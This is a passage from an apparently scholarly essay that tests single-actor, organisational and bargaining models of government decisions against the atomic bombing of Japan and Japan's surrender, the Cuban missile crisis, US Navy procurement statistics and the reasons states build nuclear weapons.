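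The people behind the article agreed on one reason for the bombing, but they had different reasons for publishing it. Stimson told Truman that he wanted to satisfy the doubts of "educators and historians". Groves wanted to protect his reputation. Conant believed that the Soviet Union would accept American proposals on atomic energy only if it thought the United States would use the bomb again, and that criticism at home made this less believable. He therefore meant the article partly to influence Moscow, though it left out the bomb's effect on Moscow. The reason Stimson gave for the bombing may still have been the main one, but his article is poor evidence that it was the only one.

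### Ending the war

Historians who broadly agree with Stimson base their argument on what Truman knew in the summer of 1945. Robert James Maddox makes this argument in American Heritage's *The Biggest Decision*, and Wilson Miscamble defends a similar view in his 2011 book, *The Most Controversial Decision*.

On 8 June a conference in the emperor's presence adopted a policy of fighting "to the bitter end". The Japanese had already inflicted nearly 50,000 casualties on the Americans at Okinawa. On 18 June Truman approved an invasion of Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, for 1 November. The Americans then learned from intercepted military messages that Japan was reinforcing the island. In June they had assumed about 350,000 defenders, but by the time of Hiroshima they had counted 560,000 in southern Kyushu alone. The actual number was closer to 900,000.

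Much of the later debate has been about how many Americans an invasion of Japan would have killed. The estimates are hard to compare because they cover different operations and count different kinds of casualties.

| Source | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall, to Truman, June 1945 | First 30 days on Kyushu | No more than 31,000 killed, wounded or missing |
| Joint War Plans Committee, June 1945 | Kyushu, then Honshu, the main island | 193,500 casualties, including about 40,000 dead |
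| Report for medical planning, July 1945 | Kyushu | Up to 394,859 casualties, not counting men killed outright |
| Stimson's article, 1947 | The whole campaign | Over 1 million casualties |
| Truman's memoirs, 1955 | The invasion | 500,000 dead |

Stimson's figure of a million casualties included the wounded, although people often repeat it as a million deaths. The New Atlantis traces the highest estimates to former president Herbert Hoover, who gave Truman a figure of 500,000 to 1 million dead. Critics of the bombing prefer the planners' lower figures. Maddox replies that senior officers removed the committee's estimate before it could reach Truman, and that Japanese reinforcements had made it obsolete by August.

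These numbers are weaker evidence about motive than the heated argument over them suggests. A president who wanted to save his soldiers would have had a reason to use the bomb even if he expected 20,000 deaths. Walker accepts that a figure that low might have been ample justification, and finds it curious that Truman and others later felt they had to exaggerate. Bernstein suspected that Truman was more uneasy about the bomb than he admitted. The inflated figures are a reason to distrust what officials said afterwards, but they don't show that officials were indifferent to casualties at the time.

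Stimson's account of a choice between the bomb and an invasion is more misleading. Malloy notes that Stimson and other defenders of the bombing insisted on this choice after the war, although the military had kept planning the invasion. Maddox himself reports that even after Hiroshima, Marshall, the army's chief of staff, was considering using atomic bombs to support the landings, so he evidently did not assume that the bomb would make an invasion unnecessary.

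### Impressing Moscow

Herbert Feis, who wrote the first thorough scholarly study of the decision, concluded in 1961 that Japan would have surrendered within months without the bomb. He thought officials were still justified in using it because they believed it would save lives. Gar Alperovitz agreed that the bomb was unnecessary, but in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) he argued that Truman knew this. Truman could have softened the surrender terms, explored Japan's approaches to Moscow or waited for the Soviet Union to attack. Since he did none of these, Alperovitz reasoned, he must have wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union in Europe and Asia.

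There is good evidence that officials saw this advantage. Stimson wrote about it repeatedly in his diary in May and June 1945. McGeorge Bundy later conceded that policymakers had been "full of hope" that the bomb would strengthen America's position, according to the Association for Asian Studies. It is harder to show that officials acted because of this advantage.

Alperovitz's argument by elimination works only if Truman compared the alternatives and preferred the bomb for some reason. If officials took the bomb's use for granted, a hidden motive is not needed to explain why they neglected the alternatives.

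It also matters whether Truman knew that the bomb was unnecessary. In 1985 Alperovitz said that several advisers, including General Dwight Eisenhower, had told Truman this. Maddox shows that Eisenhower's story changed. In his 1948 memoir, Eisenhower said he had expressed to Stimson a personal hope that the United States would never have to use such a weapon. In a later version, he said he had protested that Japan was ready to surrender, and that Stimson had become furious. He said this argument took place at his headquarters on the night news of the first atomic test arrived, but Stimson was in another city. They did discuss the bomb eleven days later, but Stimson then left for home, and Truman did not return to Washington until after Hiroshima.

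Truman's papers from Potsdam, which became public in the early 1980s, provide evidence for both sides. After Stalin told him that the Soviet Union would enter the war on 15 August, Truman wrote in his diary, "Fini Japs when that comes about." On 18 July he told his wife that the war would now end a year sooner. The same day, he wrote in his diary that Japan would give up before the Soviets came in, once the bomb appeared over its cities.

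Walker partly resolves the contradiction by looking at the dates. Truman and his advisers wanted Soviet help until they learned the details of the test, and soon afterward decided they neither needed nor wanted it. What Truman wanted at Potsdam therefore depends on the day. Even the later preference doesn't show that he used the bomb mainly because of the Soviet Union. If Truman wanted to end the war before Soviet troops advanced through Asia, he had to defeat Japan quickly, which he also wanted for other reasons.

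In *The Decision to Risk the Future*, Kuznick (2007) instead criticises Truman for recklessness, and holds him responsible regardless of his conscious intentions. Truman had heard warnings that atomic weapons might destroy civilisation. He could have promised to keep the emperor, let Stalin sign the Potsdam ultimatum, or revealed the bomb and demonstrated it if necessary, but he tried none of these and risked starting an arms race. This is a serious argument, but we can't use it to rank Truman's motives.

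### One main reason

Bernstein offered a simpler explanation in 1975. He considered five alternatives to bombing the cities: waiting for the Soviet Union to enter the war, demonstrating the bomb, softening the surrender terms, pursuing Japan's overtures and relying on conventional weapons. He argued that American officials saw each as less attractive, less workable or riskier than the bomb. They had always expected to use it, so they needed a strong reason not to, and the chance of impressing Moscow was one more reason to use it. Bernstein later doubted that even a combination of these alternatives would have ended the war before November.

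Leon Sigal thought it was a mistake to look for a national purpose behind the bombings. In a 1988 book, he explained them largely by the interests and routines of Groves and other military commanders. Walker found this useful but incomplete. Truman and Stimson had the authority to overrule Groves, and Sigal did not show why they used it so little.

Walker's position lies between Stimson's and Alperovitz's. In a talk that Wellerstein reported in 2013, Walker said that the Americans used the bomb primarily to help end the war. He considered its value in dealing with the Soviet Union real but "derivative" of that purpose. He also warned against confusing Japan's defeat with surrender. Japan could no longer win, but its overtures would have preserved far more of the old state than the Americans would accept, and its army was ready to keep fighting for better terms. Kuznick, who was at the same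 workshop, vigorously disagreed, so the consensus Walker described was not unanimous.

Despite the disputes over targets, Walker's account gives the United States one main reason for dropping the bomb, the wish to end the war, and several lesser ones. Sherwin once ranked the motives in much the same way but was less sure by 1995. He allowed that the wish to curb Stalin, the pressure to justify the project's cost, the momentum of city bombing and the desire for revenge might even have mattered more than the wish to end the war.

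The halt to atomic bombing on 10 August slightly supports Walker's view, since the United States could still have used another bomb to impress Moscow. But a third bomb would probably have added little to the effect of the first two.

If Walker is right, someone who treated the United States in July 1945 as a single actor that wanted to end the war quickly would have correctly predicted that it would use the bomb, even though Groves had another reason and some officials barely considered the alternatives.

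### A council that could not decide

The Japanese government is a harder case for the single-actor view, because its leaders were openly divided over ending the war. Six men sat on the Supreme Council for the Direction of the War: the prime minister, the foreign minister, the army and navy ministers, and the army and navy chiefs of staff. The emperor, Hirohito, normally approved what his ministers had already agreed. The cabinet also had to be unanimous, and the army minister could bring it down by resigning. The war would therefore continue by default if the leaders disagreed about ending it.

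This division shaped how Japan approached the Soviet Union, with which it still had a neutrality pact. On 12 July the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, told his ambassador in Moscow, Naotake Sato, that the emperor wanted to send an envoy to seek peace. Five days later Togo added that Japan was not asking for mediation in "anything like unconditional surrender". Sato pleaded with the government to ask the Americans directly what terms they would offer, and by the end of July he was telling Togo that immediate unconditional surrender was the only choice, but his superiors ignored him.

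The Americans were reading these messages. Army intelligence judged that Japan's "governing clique" was most probably making a coordinated effort to avoid defeat by using the Soviets and exploiting American war-weariness. Maddox thinks the Americans had good reason to be sceptical. He argues that if Japan had wanted only a promise about the emperor, it could have authorised one of its officials in neutral countries to open talks with them.

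That argument assumes Japan had a unified government that could authorise him. By Sigal's account, the army would have blocked any direct approach, so the diplomats who wanted peace could work only through Moscow. The messages could look evasive because Togo could not be clearer without losing the army's consent. Maddox is right, though, that American officials could not safely treat Togo's hopes as an offer from the people who controlled the troops.

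The council met on the morning of 9 August, a few hours after Soviet forces invaded Manchuria. News of the bombing of Nagasaki arrived during the meeting. All six members were now willing to accept the Potsdam terms in some form, but insisted on keeping the emperor. On the usual account, they split evenly over whether to set any other conditions.

| Members | Conditions for surrender |
|---|---|
| Kantaro Suzuki (prime minister), Togo, Mitsumasa Yonai (navy minister) | Japan keeps the emperor |
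| Korechika Anami (army minister), Yoshijiro Umezu (army chief of staff), Soemu Toyoda (navy chief of staff) | Japan keeps the emperor, disarms its own troops, tries its own war criminals and limits or avoids an occupation |

The two army leaders voted as Allison's rule about offices would predict, but the two navy leaders disagreed with each other. Their service had lost most of its ships, and they drew different conclusions from that, so knowing their offices would not have been enough to predict their votes.

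The cabinet met later that day and could not agree either. Shortly before midnight, Suzuki brought the council before the emperor and asked him to choose, instead of presenting a unanimous recommendation. At about two in the morning on 10 August, Hirohito chose Togo's single condition. Japan sent its surrender offer that day.

The Allies replied that the emperor's authority would be subject to their supreme commander. The military chiefs thought this unacceptable, and the argument began again. On 14 August Hirohito met his ministers and commanders a second time and told them to accept. Anami signed the decision with the rest of the cabinet.

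That night a group of officers led by Major Kenji Hatanaka tried to stop the surrender. They killed the commander of the Imperial Guards division, forged orders in his name and used his troops to seize the palace grounds. They looked for the recording of the emperor's surrender speech but could not find it. Senior officers refused to join them. Near dawn General Shizuichi Tanaka, who commanded the army in the Tokyo area, arrived and ordered the troops to withdraw. Anami and Hatanaka killed themselves, and Japanese radio broadcast the speech at noon on 15 August.

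The rebels had needed forged orders because the guards were used to obeying their commander, and the same habit helped Tanaka end the revolt. In *To Bear the Unbearable*, Frank emphasises how uncertain it was that the armed forces would obey even the emperor. Hirohito could settle his ministers' dispute, but Japan acted on his decision only because most of its commanders complied with it.

### The bomb or the Soviet attack

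Stimson credited the bomb with ending the war. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, a historian who worked with Japanese, Russian and American sources, gave more weight to the Soviet attack. In *Racing the Enemy* (2005), he observed that American historians had concentrated on the bomb, Japanese historians on the emperor's decision and Russian historians on the fighting in Asia. His article *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2025, also addresses what drove Japan to surrender.

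Hasegawa argues that Japanese leaders hoped to inflict such heavy losses on an invasion force that the Americans would offer better terms, and to have Moscow arrange those terms. The bombing of Hiroshima was a terrible blow, but the Americans had already burned many Japanese cities, and both parts of the plan were still possible afterwards. Togo kept asking Moscow for an answer. The Soviet attack ended any hope of mediation and opened a second front, and the council met within hours.

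The main reply is that Hirohito had already made up his mind before the Soviet attack. Togo said after the war that the emperor had told him on 8 August that the war must end. Frank says new evidence confirms that it was the bomb that moved him. If so, the bomb persuaded the man who later broke the deadlock. But the emperor had also wanted peace in July, when he was ready to send an envoy to Moscow, and saying that the war must end did not yet mean accepting the Allied terms.

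The council's delay is also hard to interpret. It might mean that Hiroshima had not changed the members' minds, or only that they were still finding out what had happened there. According to the Council for a Livable World, a Japanese study of the decision, first published in 1965, convincingly refutes the idea that Japan was about to surrender anyway.

Hirohito's public explanations do little to establish why Japan surrendered. He mentioned a new and cruel bomb in his broadcast of 15 August, but two days later, in a message to the armed forces, he left out the bomb and mentioned the Soviet attack, which the broadcast had omitted. Each explanation may have been chosen to suit its audience. Navy Minister Yonai was franker in private. Rear Admiral Sokichi Takagi recorded him saying on 12 August that the bombs and the Soviet entry were in a sense gifts from heaven, because Japan could now stop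 fighting without admitting that it was doing so for domestic reasons. For Yonai, they were partly a justification for ending the war, which he already wanted to do.

To separate the two causes, a historian would need to know what Japan would have done after each one alone, and the war provided very little evidence of that.

| | No Soviet attack | Soviet attack |
|---|---|---|
| **No atomic bomb** | Before 6 August: Japan fights on | Never happened |
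| **Atomic bomb** | 6–8 August: no surrender offer in less than three days | From 9 August: surrender offer the next day |

The second bomb fell on the same day as the Soviet attack, which makes the comparison worse still. Even a much longer record might not allow us to say that the bomb contributed, say, 60% of the cause. Suppose surrender required two things: the emperor had to intervene, and the army had to obey him. Suppose also that the bomb affected only the first and the Soviet attack only the second. Let the bomb raise the chance that the emperor would intervene from 10% to 80%, and the Soviet attack raise the chance that the army would obey from 20% to 70%. These numbers are invented. The chance of surrender is the product of the two:

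- With neither shock, 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.
- With the bomb alone, 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%.
- With the Soviet attack alone, 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%.
- With both, 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.

Adding the bomb first raises the chance of surrender by 14 percentage points, while adding it after the Soviet attack raises the chance by 49 points. Neither figure is the bomb's true share of the effect, because each shock matters more when the other is present. The effects were surely harder to separate in Tokyo, since both shocks reached the same people. Walker sees no easy way to disentangle them, which seems the safest conclusion.

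The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, concluded that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the bomb, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Stimson cited one of the Survey's reports to support his claim about the bomb. Both claims can be true if the bomb only brought the surrender forward, but then it was less decisive than his readers probably supposed.

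### What the archives can settle

New documents have improved the debate several times. Researchers first gained access to Stimson's diary in 1959, and the United States declassified many of the intercepted Japanese messages only in 1995. Historians can often use sources like these to establish who said what, when and to whom. They have traced casualty estimates to the offices that made them and shown that Truman's view of Soviet help changed within days. Such findings can refute an account that depends on someone knowing a fact before he learned it.

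Weighing motives is harder, because people rarely write down which of their reasons would have been enough. Stimson's diary shows that he wanted both to save soldiers' lives and to restrain Stalin, but not what he would have recommended if he had had only one of those aims. Japanese leaders' motives are even harder to weigh, because officials in Tokyo burned many files before the occupation began. Historians therefore depend heavily on what survivors said later, when some of them wanted to protect the emperor or themselves.

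The National Security Archive, which publishes a large collection of documents on the bombings, lists several questions about what would have happened otherwise, including whether Japan would have surrendered sooner if the Allies had promised to let it keep its emperor, and whether the Soviet declaration of war would have been enough to make Japan surrender. The editors say they will not try to answer these questions.

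## The Cuban missile crisis as a test of the theories

Allison built his case for the organisational and bargaining models mainly on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On 14 October an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President John Kennedy learned of them two days later. He spent most of a week secretly discussing what to do with a group of advisers known as ExComm. None of the advisers wanted to ignore the missiles, according to The New York Review of Books, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured the most extreme response. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. Soviet ships carrying weapons turned back on 24 October. According to Commentary's *The Missiles of October*, the Soviets denounced the blockade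 for several days, then proposed trading their missiles in Cuba for American ones in Turkey. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would take his missiles home.

Allison's first accounts relied heavily on memoirs, interviews and congressional hearings. But Kennedy had secretly taped many of his meetings, and by the late 1990s scholars could read the transcripts as well as files from the Soviet leadership. In their 1999 edition, Allison and Zelikow admitted that some of the original explanations were incorrect. The transcripts also need care. Zelikow helped edit them, and History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, According to Harvard* complains that they exist in four published versions, with corrections the editors did not mark.

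Hoyt (2000) lists several prominent critiques that preceded the new edition, including a 1992 article by the political scientist David Welch on the organisational and bargaining models. Bernstein thought that even the new edition failed to explain the crisis. Allison and Zelikow partly concede this in their preface, where they warn that someone who reads only the crisis chapters will not come away with a confident account of what happened. They choose the evidence for each account to suit one model, so the accounts cannot show which model is right. But several of Allison's 1971 claims were specific enough to be proved wrong, and the new evidence bears on them directly.

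### Missile sites in plain view

The Soviets shipped their missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, but then set them up in open fields, in the same layout they used at home. Some analysts wondered whether Moscow had wanted the Americans to find them. Allison argued that the crews did what they had always done, and that nobody had ever needed to hide a missile site inside the Soviet Union.

Later evidence has mostly supported this explanation. How well the Soviet government kept its secret depended on which organisation was responsible. A special unit of the Soviet General Staff planned the secret voyage, but a different command took over when the equipment reached Cuba, and its missile teams had no routine for camouflaging construction. They also brought a spare missile for each pair of launchers, as they did at home, although the Americans would almost certainly have destroyed the launchers before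 anyone could reload them.

Habit only partly explains why the missiles were so poorly hidden. Officials who visited Cuba had told Khrushchev that its forests would hide them. General Anatoli Gribkov, whom the General Staff sent to inspect the work, later wrote that only someone with no technical competence could have thought so. The crews also had orders to be ready by early November, and working under netting in the tropical heat would have slowed them down. After Kennedy's speech they did put up nets, paint the missile covers and work more at night, so they could have done more of this earlier. An officer ordered both to hide the work and to finish it by a certain date may put the deadline first, whatever his routines are. Some of the blame therefore belongs to the leaders who relied on a bad report when they gave both orders.

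The new evidence changed the story of the anti-aircraft missiles more. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen found it inexplicable that the Soviets had not readied their air defences before the nuclear missiles arrived. But Khrushchev had seen the danger, and in July he had the anti-aircraft missiles sent first to deal with U-2s. They were apparently ready by 9 October. Five days later Soviet crews watched a U-2 fly over the missile sites and did nothing, because their standing orders seem to have let them fire only if attacked.

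Allison and Zelikow infer that whoever wrote those orders had not heard what Khrushchev wanted. They cite no document that confirms this, and they acknowledge that the crews may simply have been unsure what they were tracking.

Bad news also passed poorly up the chain of command. On 18 October General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, told Gribkov he suspected that the Americans had found the missile sites. The same day the Soviet foreign minister met Kennedy and reported home that the Cuban situation was "completely satisfactory". The Kremlin did not seriously worry about discovery until 22 October.

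### The air strike nobody could guarantee

Kennedy was at first strongly attracted to an air strike. On 21 October he met General Walter Sweeney, who was in charge of planning it, and learned that the military could offer to destroy at most 90% of the known missiles. Allison called this estimate false. In his account, the Air Force had reused existing contingency plans for dealing with Fidel Castro and had never properly studied the small "surgical" strike that the politicians wanted. It had dismissed that option because the missiles were "mobile", although moving and reassembling one would have taken six days.

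Most of this charge has been refuted. In August, Kennedy had asked for studies of an attack, and Sweeney's staff had been working on realistic plans since then. They practised bombing a model of a Cuban aircraft shelter in Nevada and measured the results. The planners used standard statistical methods to work out how many aircraft would give a 90% chance of destroying a target, and found that a much higher chance would require disproportionately more aircraft. Allison learned much of this in 1978 from Merritt Olsen, a former researcher at the RAND Corporation, and the available Defense Department records agree with it.

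An attack with a 90% chance of destroying each launcher would also probably have left at least one intact. The Soviets had six sites for medium-range missiles, with four launchers each. If the results were independent, the chance of destroying all 24 launchers would be 0.9^24, or about 8%. With a 95% chance for each launcher, it would still be only about 29%. Any president who feared that a single surviving missile might hit an American city would have hesitated, however his government was organised.

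The Air Force did shape the choice, in a less sinister way than Allison first thought. It believed strongly in suppressing the enemy's air defences before sending pilots to attack anything else. Largely for this reason, the preferred plan grew within a week from 194 sorties (single flights by single aircraft) to between 350 and 500. Former secretary of state Dean Acheson, who wanted a narrow strike, complained about the military's "trimmings". But some of the growth was unrelated to this doctrine, because new photographs kept revealing more targets and the Air Force had no defences ready in the south-east that could stop Soviet-built fighters in Cuba from bombing Miami.

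By 25 October low-level photographs had shown how exposed the missiles were, and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told Kennedy that a few aircraft would now have a fair chance of destroying them. Civilian experts had also rechecked the assumptions behind the earlier estimate. They now thought the missiles could be moved in perhaps 48 hours, but that the Americans could track them.

A better estimate might not have removed Kennedy's other reasons to hold back. A surprise attack would look like Pearl Harbor, and the Soviets might respond by moving against West Berlin.

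### Where the Navy drew the line

Allison claimed that the Navy had disobeyed the president. On 23 October the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think. Kennedy agreed and gave the order. Allison calculated from the time and place of the first boarding that an American destroyer must have been waiting about 500 miles from Cuba. He took this to be the Navy's original line and concluded that the Navy had never moved it.

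It was the new line, and it replaced a plan to stop ships about 800 miles out, beyond the range of Soviet bombers in Cuba. McNamara resisted the change and Kennedy overruled him. The *Kimovsk*, which was carrying missiles, crossed the 800-mile line during the night, and under the first plan the Navy would probably have tried to stop it soon after dawn on the 24th. By late that morning Washington had confirmed that the ship had turned round. Kennedy's order to move the line, which Allison thought the Navy had ignored, may have prevented a fight over some of the most sensitive equipment in the Soviet armed forces.

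Kennedy and his advisers then managed the blockade almost ship by ship. They let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* continue after it identified itself, and after some debate they let an East German passenger ship through. When a Swedish freighter under Soviet charter ignored American signals, the White House decided not to let the Navy fire on it.

Civilian leaders had less control over what happened under water. The Navy was hunting Soviet submarines near the blockade line, and on the 24th Kennedy heard that American ships would signal to them to surface by dropping small depth charges. The State Department thought this was standard practice, but McNamara had had it drawn up only the day before. Kennedy said he did not want the first thing they attacked to be a Soviet submarine. McNamara replied that holding the commanders back could lead to the loss of an American ship, and Kennedy gave way.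 He apparently did not know that each submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. The danger came partly from a civilian leader's new instruction, which is hard to explain with a theory that attributes such dangers to old routines.

By one account, McNamara was alarmed when he visited the Navy's operations room and learned that destroyers were holding a submarine down several hundred miles from the blockade line. Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, told him this was common practice. When McNamara asked about the plan for the blockade, Anderson handed him a thick notebook, and McNamara pushed it aside.

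### The missiles in Turkey

The United States had put Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, within range of the Soviet Union. Allison reported in 1971 that Kennedy had ordered their removal well before the crisis and was angry to find them still there. The story became a favourite example of a bureaucracy ignoring its president.

The story that Kennedy had ordered the missiles out of Turkey before the crisis was wrong. In 1961 he had the decision to deploy them reviewed, but the Turks objected to removing them. After a hostile meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna, he let the deployment go ahead. In August 1962 he asked the Defense Department only to study what could be done to get them out. Allison and Zelikow found no sign on the tapes that Kennedy ever thought he had ordered their removal. They suspect that people close to him, including his brother Robert, confused this history with something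 that happened during the crisis.

In the week after his speech, Kennedy thought he had made it clear that the State Department should start talking privately to the Turks about the missiles. Instead, the department consulted American ambassadors and tied the subject to its own plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, which was months or years away. On 27 October Kennedy asked, "Have we had any conversations in Turkey, with the Turks?" and was told that there had been none. This failure was smaller than the one in the legend, but it is better documented because the exchange was taped.

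Kennedy was asking because Khrushchev had just demanded the removal of the Jupiters in a public radio broadcast. Kennedy assumed that Khrushchev had gone public to cause "maximum tension and embarrassment". One of Khrushchev's staff later gave a more practical reason. A private message had to go by telegram to the Soviet embassy to be decoded and translated, which added about ten hours. Radio was faster, he said, and nobody in Moscow had thought about the embarrassment. He was remembering this thirty years later and may have been trying to make his side look innocent, but if he was right, Kennedy saw a deliberate strategy in a choice made to save time.

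### Events that nobody ordered

The most dangerous day was Saturday 27 October. A U-2 from Alaska, on a routine flight to collect fallout from Soviet nuclear tests, lost its way and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off to protect it. Because Kennedy had ordered a worldwide alert, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and only the pilots controlled whether to fire them. There is no evidence that any senior official knew this at the time. The U-2 got home. By the time McNamara's order to cancel such flights reached the base, another U-2 had taken off, and the base had to recall it.

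The same day, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island gave the order without asking Moscow. Khrushchev had wanted his air defences to stop U-2s while the missile sites were still secret. The crews didn't fire then, but they did two weeks later, when it might have started a war.

American destroyers were meanwhile dropping signalling charges around a Soviet submarine, B-59. An officer on board recalled decades later that the captain, exhausted and out of contact with Moscow, thought war might have begun and wanted to prepare the submarine's nuclear torpedo until others calmed him down. The story rests largely on that one recollection, though the submarine certainly had the torpedo.

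Other incidents that week attracted less attention at the time:

| What happened | How it came about |
|---|---|
| A California base test-launched a long-range missile on 26 October | The test was on a schedule from before the crisis, and nobody stopped it when the base armed most of its other missiles |
| Radar operators reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida on 28 October | One station ran a test tape by mistake while another was tracking a satellite |
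| Nuclear bombers moved to civilian airports, some of them within range of the missiles in Cuba | The bomber force followed its dispersal plan, despite McNamara's policy of keeping cities out of a nuclear exchange |
| Many American aircraft in Europe went on nuclear alert | The local Air Force commander followed the wishes of his service in Washington, although NATO's commander was trying to avoid an alert |

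The political scientist Scott Sagan investigated such cases in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, comparing two views of dangerous technology. One holds that good training and back-up systems can make an organisation extremely reliable. The other, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that accidents are bound to happen eventually in any complicated, tightly connected system. Sagan thought the history of American nuclear forces fitted Perrow's view better. The false alarm of 28 October is a good example, because a safety measure helped to cause it. The station tracking the satellite had only recently started work, to provide extra coverage.

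Defenders of the more hopeful view can reply that none of these incidents led to war. By Sagan's own count, American B-52 bombers flew more than 2,000 missions during the crisis without a crash. Allison and Zelikow put more weight on luck, judging that leaders "only barely" kept control (quoted in Hood, *Crisis Management and Decision-Making*, 2020). A single crisis cannot settle the matter. If such a crisis had a 10% chance of ending in accidental war, it would still usually end peacefully, and people might well credit the procedures for that outcome.

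### What the leaders controlled

On the evening of 27 October Kennedy met a few of his advisers and then sent his brother Robert to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy told him that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within months, as long as the Soviets kept the promise secret. Neither the Turks nor most of ExComm knew about the promise. Kennedy had failed to get the State Department to prepare for a trade, so he made one without the department. The Americans removed the Jupiters in early 1963.

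Officials concealed this bargain for years. Bernstein notes that their accounts of a tough and resolute Kennedy generally dominated both scholarly and popular understanding into the mid-1980s. An analyst who used the rational actor model to infer American aims from the government's public actions would have underestimated how much Kennedy was willing to give up. The analyst would have made this error even though Kennedy was firmly in charge, because the analyst did not know what he had done.

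Kennedy also held the military back after the U-2 was shot down over Cuba. Existing plans called for an attack on the anti-aircraft site responsible, but he decided to wait for Khrushchev's answer. If the Soviets kept firing, he meant to attack all the sites at once.

Khrushchev had comparable power over the decisions he made himself. On 22 October the Soviet leadership drafted an instruction that would have let Pliyev use short-range nuclear weapons against an American invasion. The defence minister warned that the Americans might intercept it and strike first, so the leadership told Pliyev to wait for Moscow's permission. Four days later Pliyev moved some warheads closer to their missiles on his own authority, and his superiors sharply reminded him of the order. No lock or code would have stopped him from using the weapons, so Moscow relied on his obedience. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw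 the missiles, his forces in Cuba packed them and shipped them home.

The same army had failed to carry out Khrushchev's wish to keep U-2s away from the missile sites. The difference seems to be that soldiers can pack up a missile without knowing why their leader wants it gone, but the air defence crews needed instructions that reflected his purpose to shoot down the right aircraft on the right day. People in at least one office between him and the crews apparently did not know that purpose. On the American side, Kennedy could decide what to do about each ship at the blockade line because the ships were few and slow. But his nuclear alert roughly doubled the number of weapons the bomber force had ready for use, to nearly 3,000, and set thousands of people to work on plans he had never read.

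Kennedy's attention alone was not enough, as he found with the Turks. He got his way on the Jupiters once he could act through his brother and a foreign ambassador. He could leave most of his advisers out of the most delicate decision of the crisis, which also makes the bargaining model look weaker at the top than Allison suggested. But it mattered a great deal who the president was. Hood quotes Robert Kennedy's recollection that if six of the fourteen advisers involved had been president, "the world might have been blown up". John Kennedy's purposes also changed during the week. He said on 22 October that he had not really given up the idea of a quick air strike until the previous morning. Someone who had known exactly what he wanted on 16 October would probably have predicted an attack.

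## Statistical tests, group experiments and forecasting records

The Cuban missile crisis is a single unusual case in which a president gave a decision nearly all his attention. Most government decisions get far less. To find out how often quarrels and habits inside a government change what it does, researchers have to compare many decisions, including routine ones.

### What the admirals bought

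Bargaining among officials should be especially likely to affect what a navy buys. American naval officers make their careers in aircraft, submarines or surface ships, and writers on the Navy often call these rival groups unions. The Navy's senior officer, the chief of naval operations, comes from one of them and has a large say in the budget. According to the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", officials' views depend on the jobs they hold. If their views also depend on the jobs they used to hold, a chief who was an aviator should favour aircraft.

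Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, tested Allison's bargaining model on four decades of Navy records. He chose the Navy because even the model's critics expected it to work best on budgets and procurement, where presidents seldom interfere. Rhodes found no sign in Lyndon Johnson's presidential papers, for example, that Johnson had ever considered what the whole fleet should look like, although much of it was about to become obsolete at the same time.

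For the budgets of 1956 to 1988, Rhodes took the share of the Navy's procurement money that went to aircraft and fitted an equation of this form:

share = *a* + *b* × (aviator in charge) + *c* × (submariner in charge) + *d* × (country at war) + *e* × (year).

Each bracket except the last is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is not. If aviators favoured aircraft, *b* should have been clearly above zero, but Rhodes could not distinguish it from zero. The only clear pattern was a slow decline in the share over the years, whoever was in charge.

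Rhodes ran similar tests on the tonnage of new ships and on changes in the make-up of the fleet, which also depends on which ships the Navy retires. Again, the chief's background did not have the effect that the bargaining model predicted. The Navy built fewer surface warships under chiefs who were submariners, but it did not build more submarines. Rhodes gave this result little weight because no submariner had held the post between 1947 and 1982.

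One chief, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, claimed to have had the effect that Rhodes was looking for. Zumwalt, a surface officer, wrote in his memoirs that he had corrected his predecessors' excessive emphasis on aviation. Under him, aircraft took an average of 34.5% of the procurement budget, slightly less than the 35.5% average under his three predecessors but more than the 31.6% under the last of them. Zumwalt may have fought hard over the budget and honestly remembered winning. Much of the early evidence for bureaucratic politics came from insiders' memoirs, and his case shows the risk of relying on them.

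Rhodes could have missed a modest effect, because he had 33 budgets but far fewer chiefs. Civilian leaders also seem to have preferred moderates, and Louis Denfeld, who became chief in 1947, reportedly struck a bargain with the aviators to get their support. If an officer can become chief only by promising to treat the other groups fairly, his background will not predict what he buys, even though bargaining matters a great deal.

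Rhodes found that he could predict changes in the fleet better from the prevailing ideas about naval warfare, especially those of Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval historian whose writings had shaped how American officers thought about sea power. He did not conclude that the United States had behaved like a single rational actor, either. But a shared idea can make officials in different offices want much the same thing. An outsider might then predict their decisions without knowing about their quarrels, but would need to establish what the idea was before looking at the ships.

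### Why states build nuclear weapons

Too few countries have built nuclear weapons for statistics of this kind to be much use. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) instead compared three explanations case by case.

| Explanation | Why a state builds the bomb | Why a state gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A rival threatens it, and it cannot rely on an ally for protection | The threat fades |
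| Domestic politics | Scientists, officers or politicians who would gain from a programme win control of the decision | Their coalition loses power |
| Norms | Its leaders think that a great or modern state has one | Its leaders come to think that respectable states do without |

The security explanation treats the state as a single actor, and most policymakers took it for granted when Sagan was writing. He thought it fitted India badly. China defeated India in a war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. A single actor worried about China should have started a crash programme or looked for a nuclear ally, but India did neither consistently. American intelligence had estimated that India could test a weapon by 1967 or 1968, but India did not test one until 1974.

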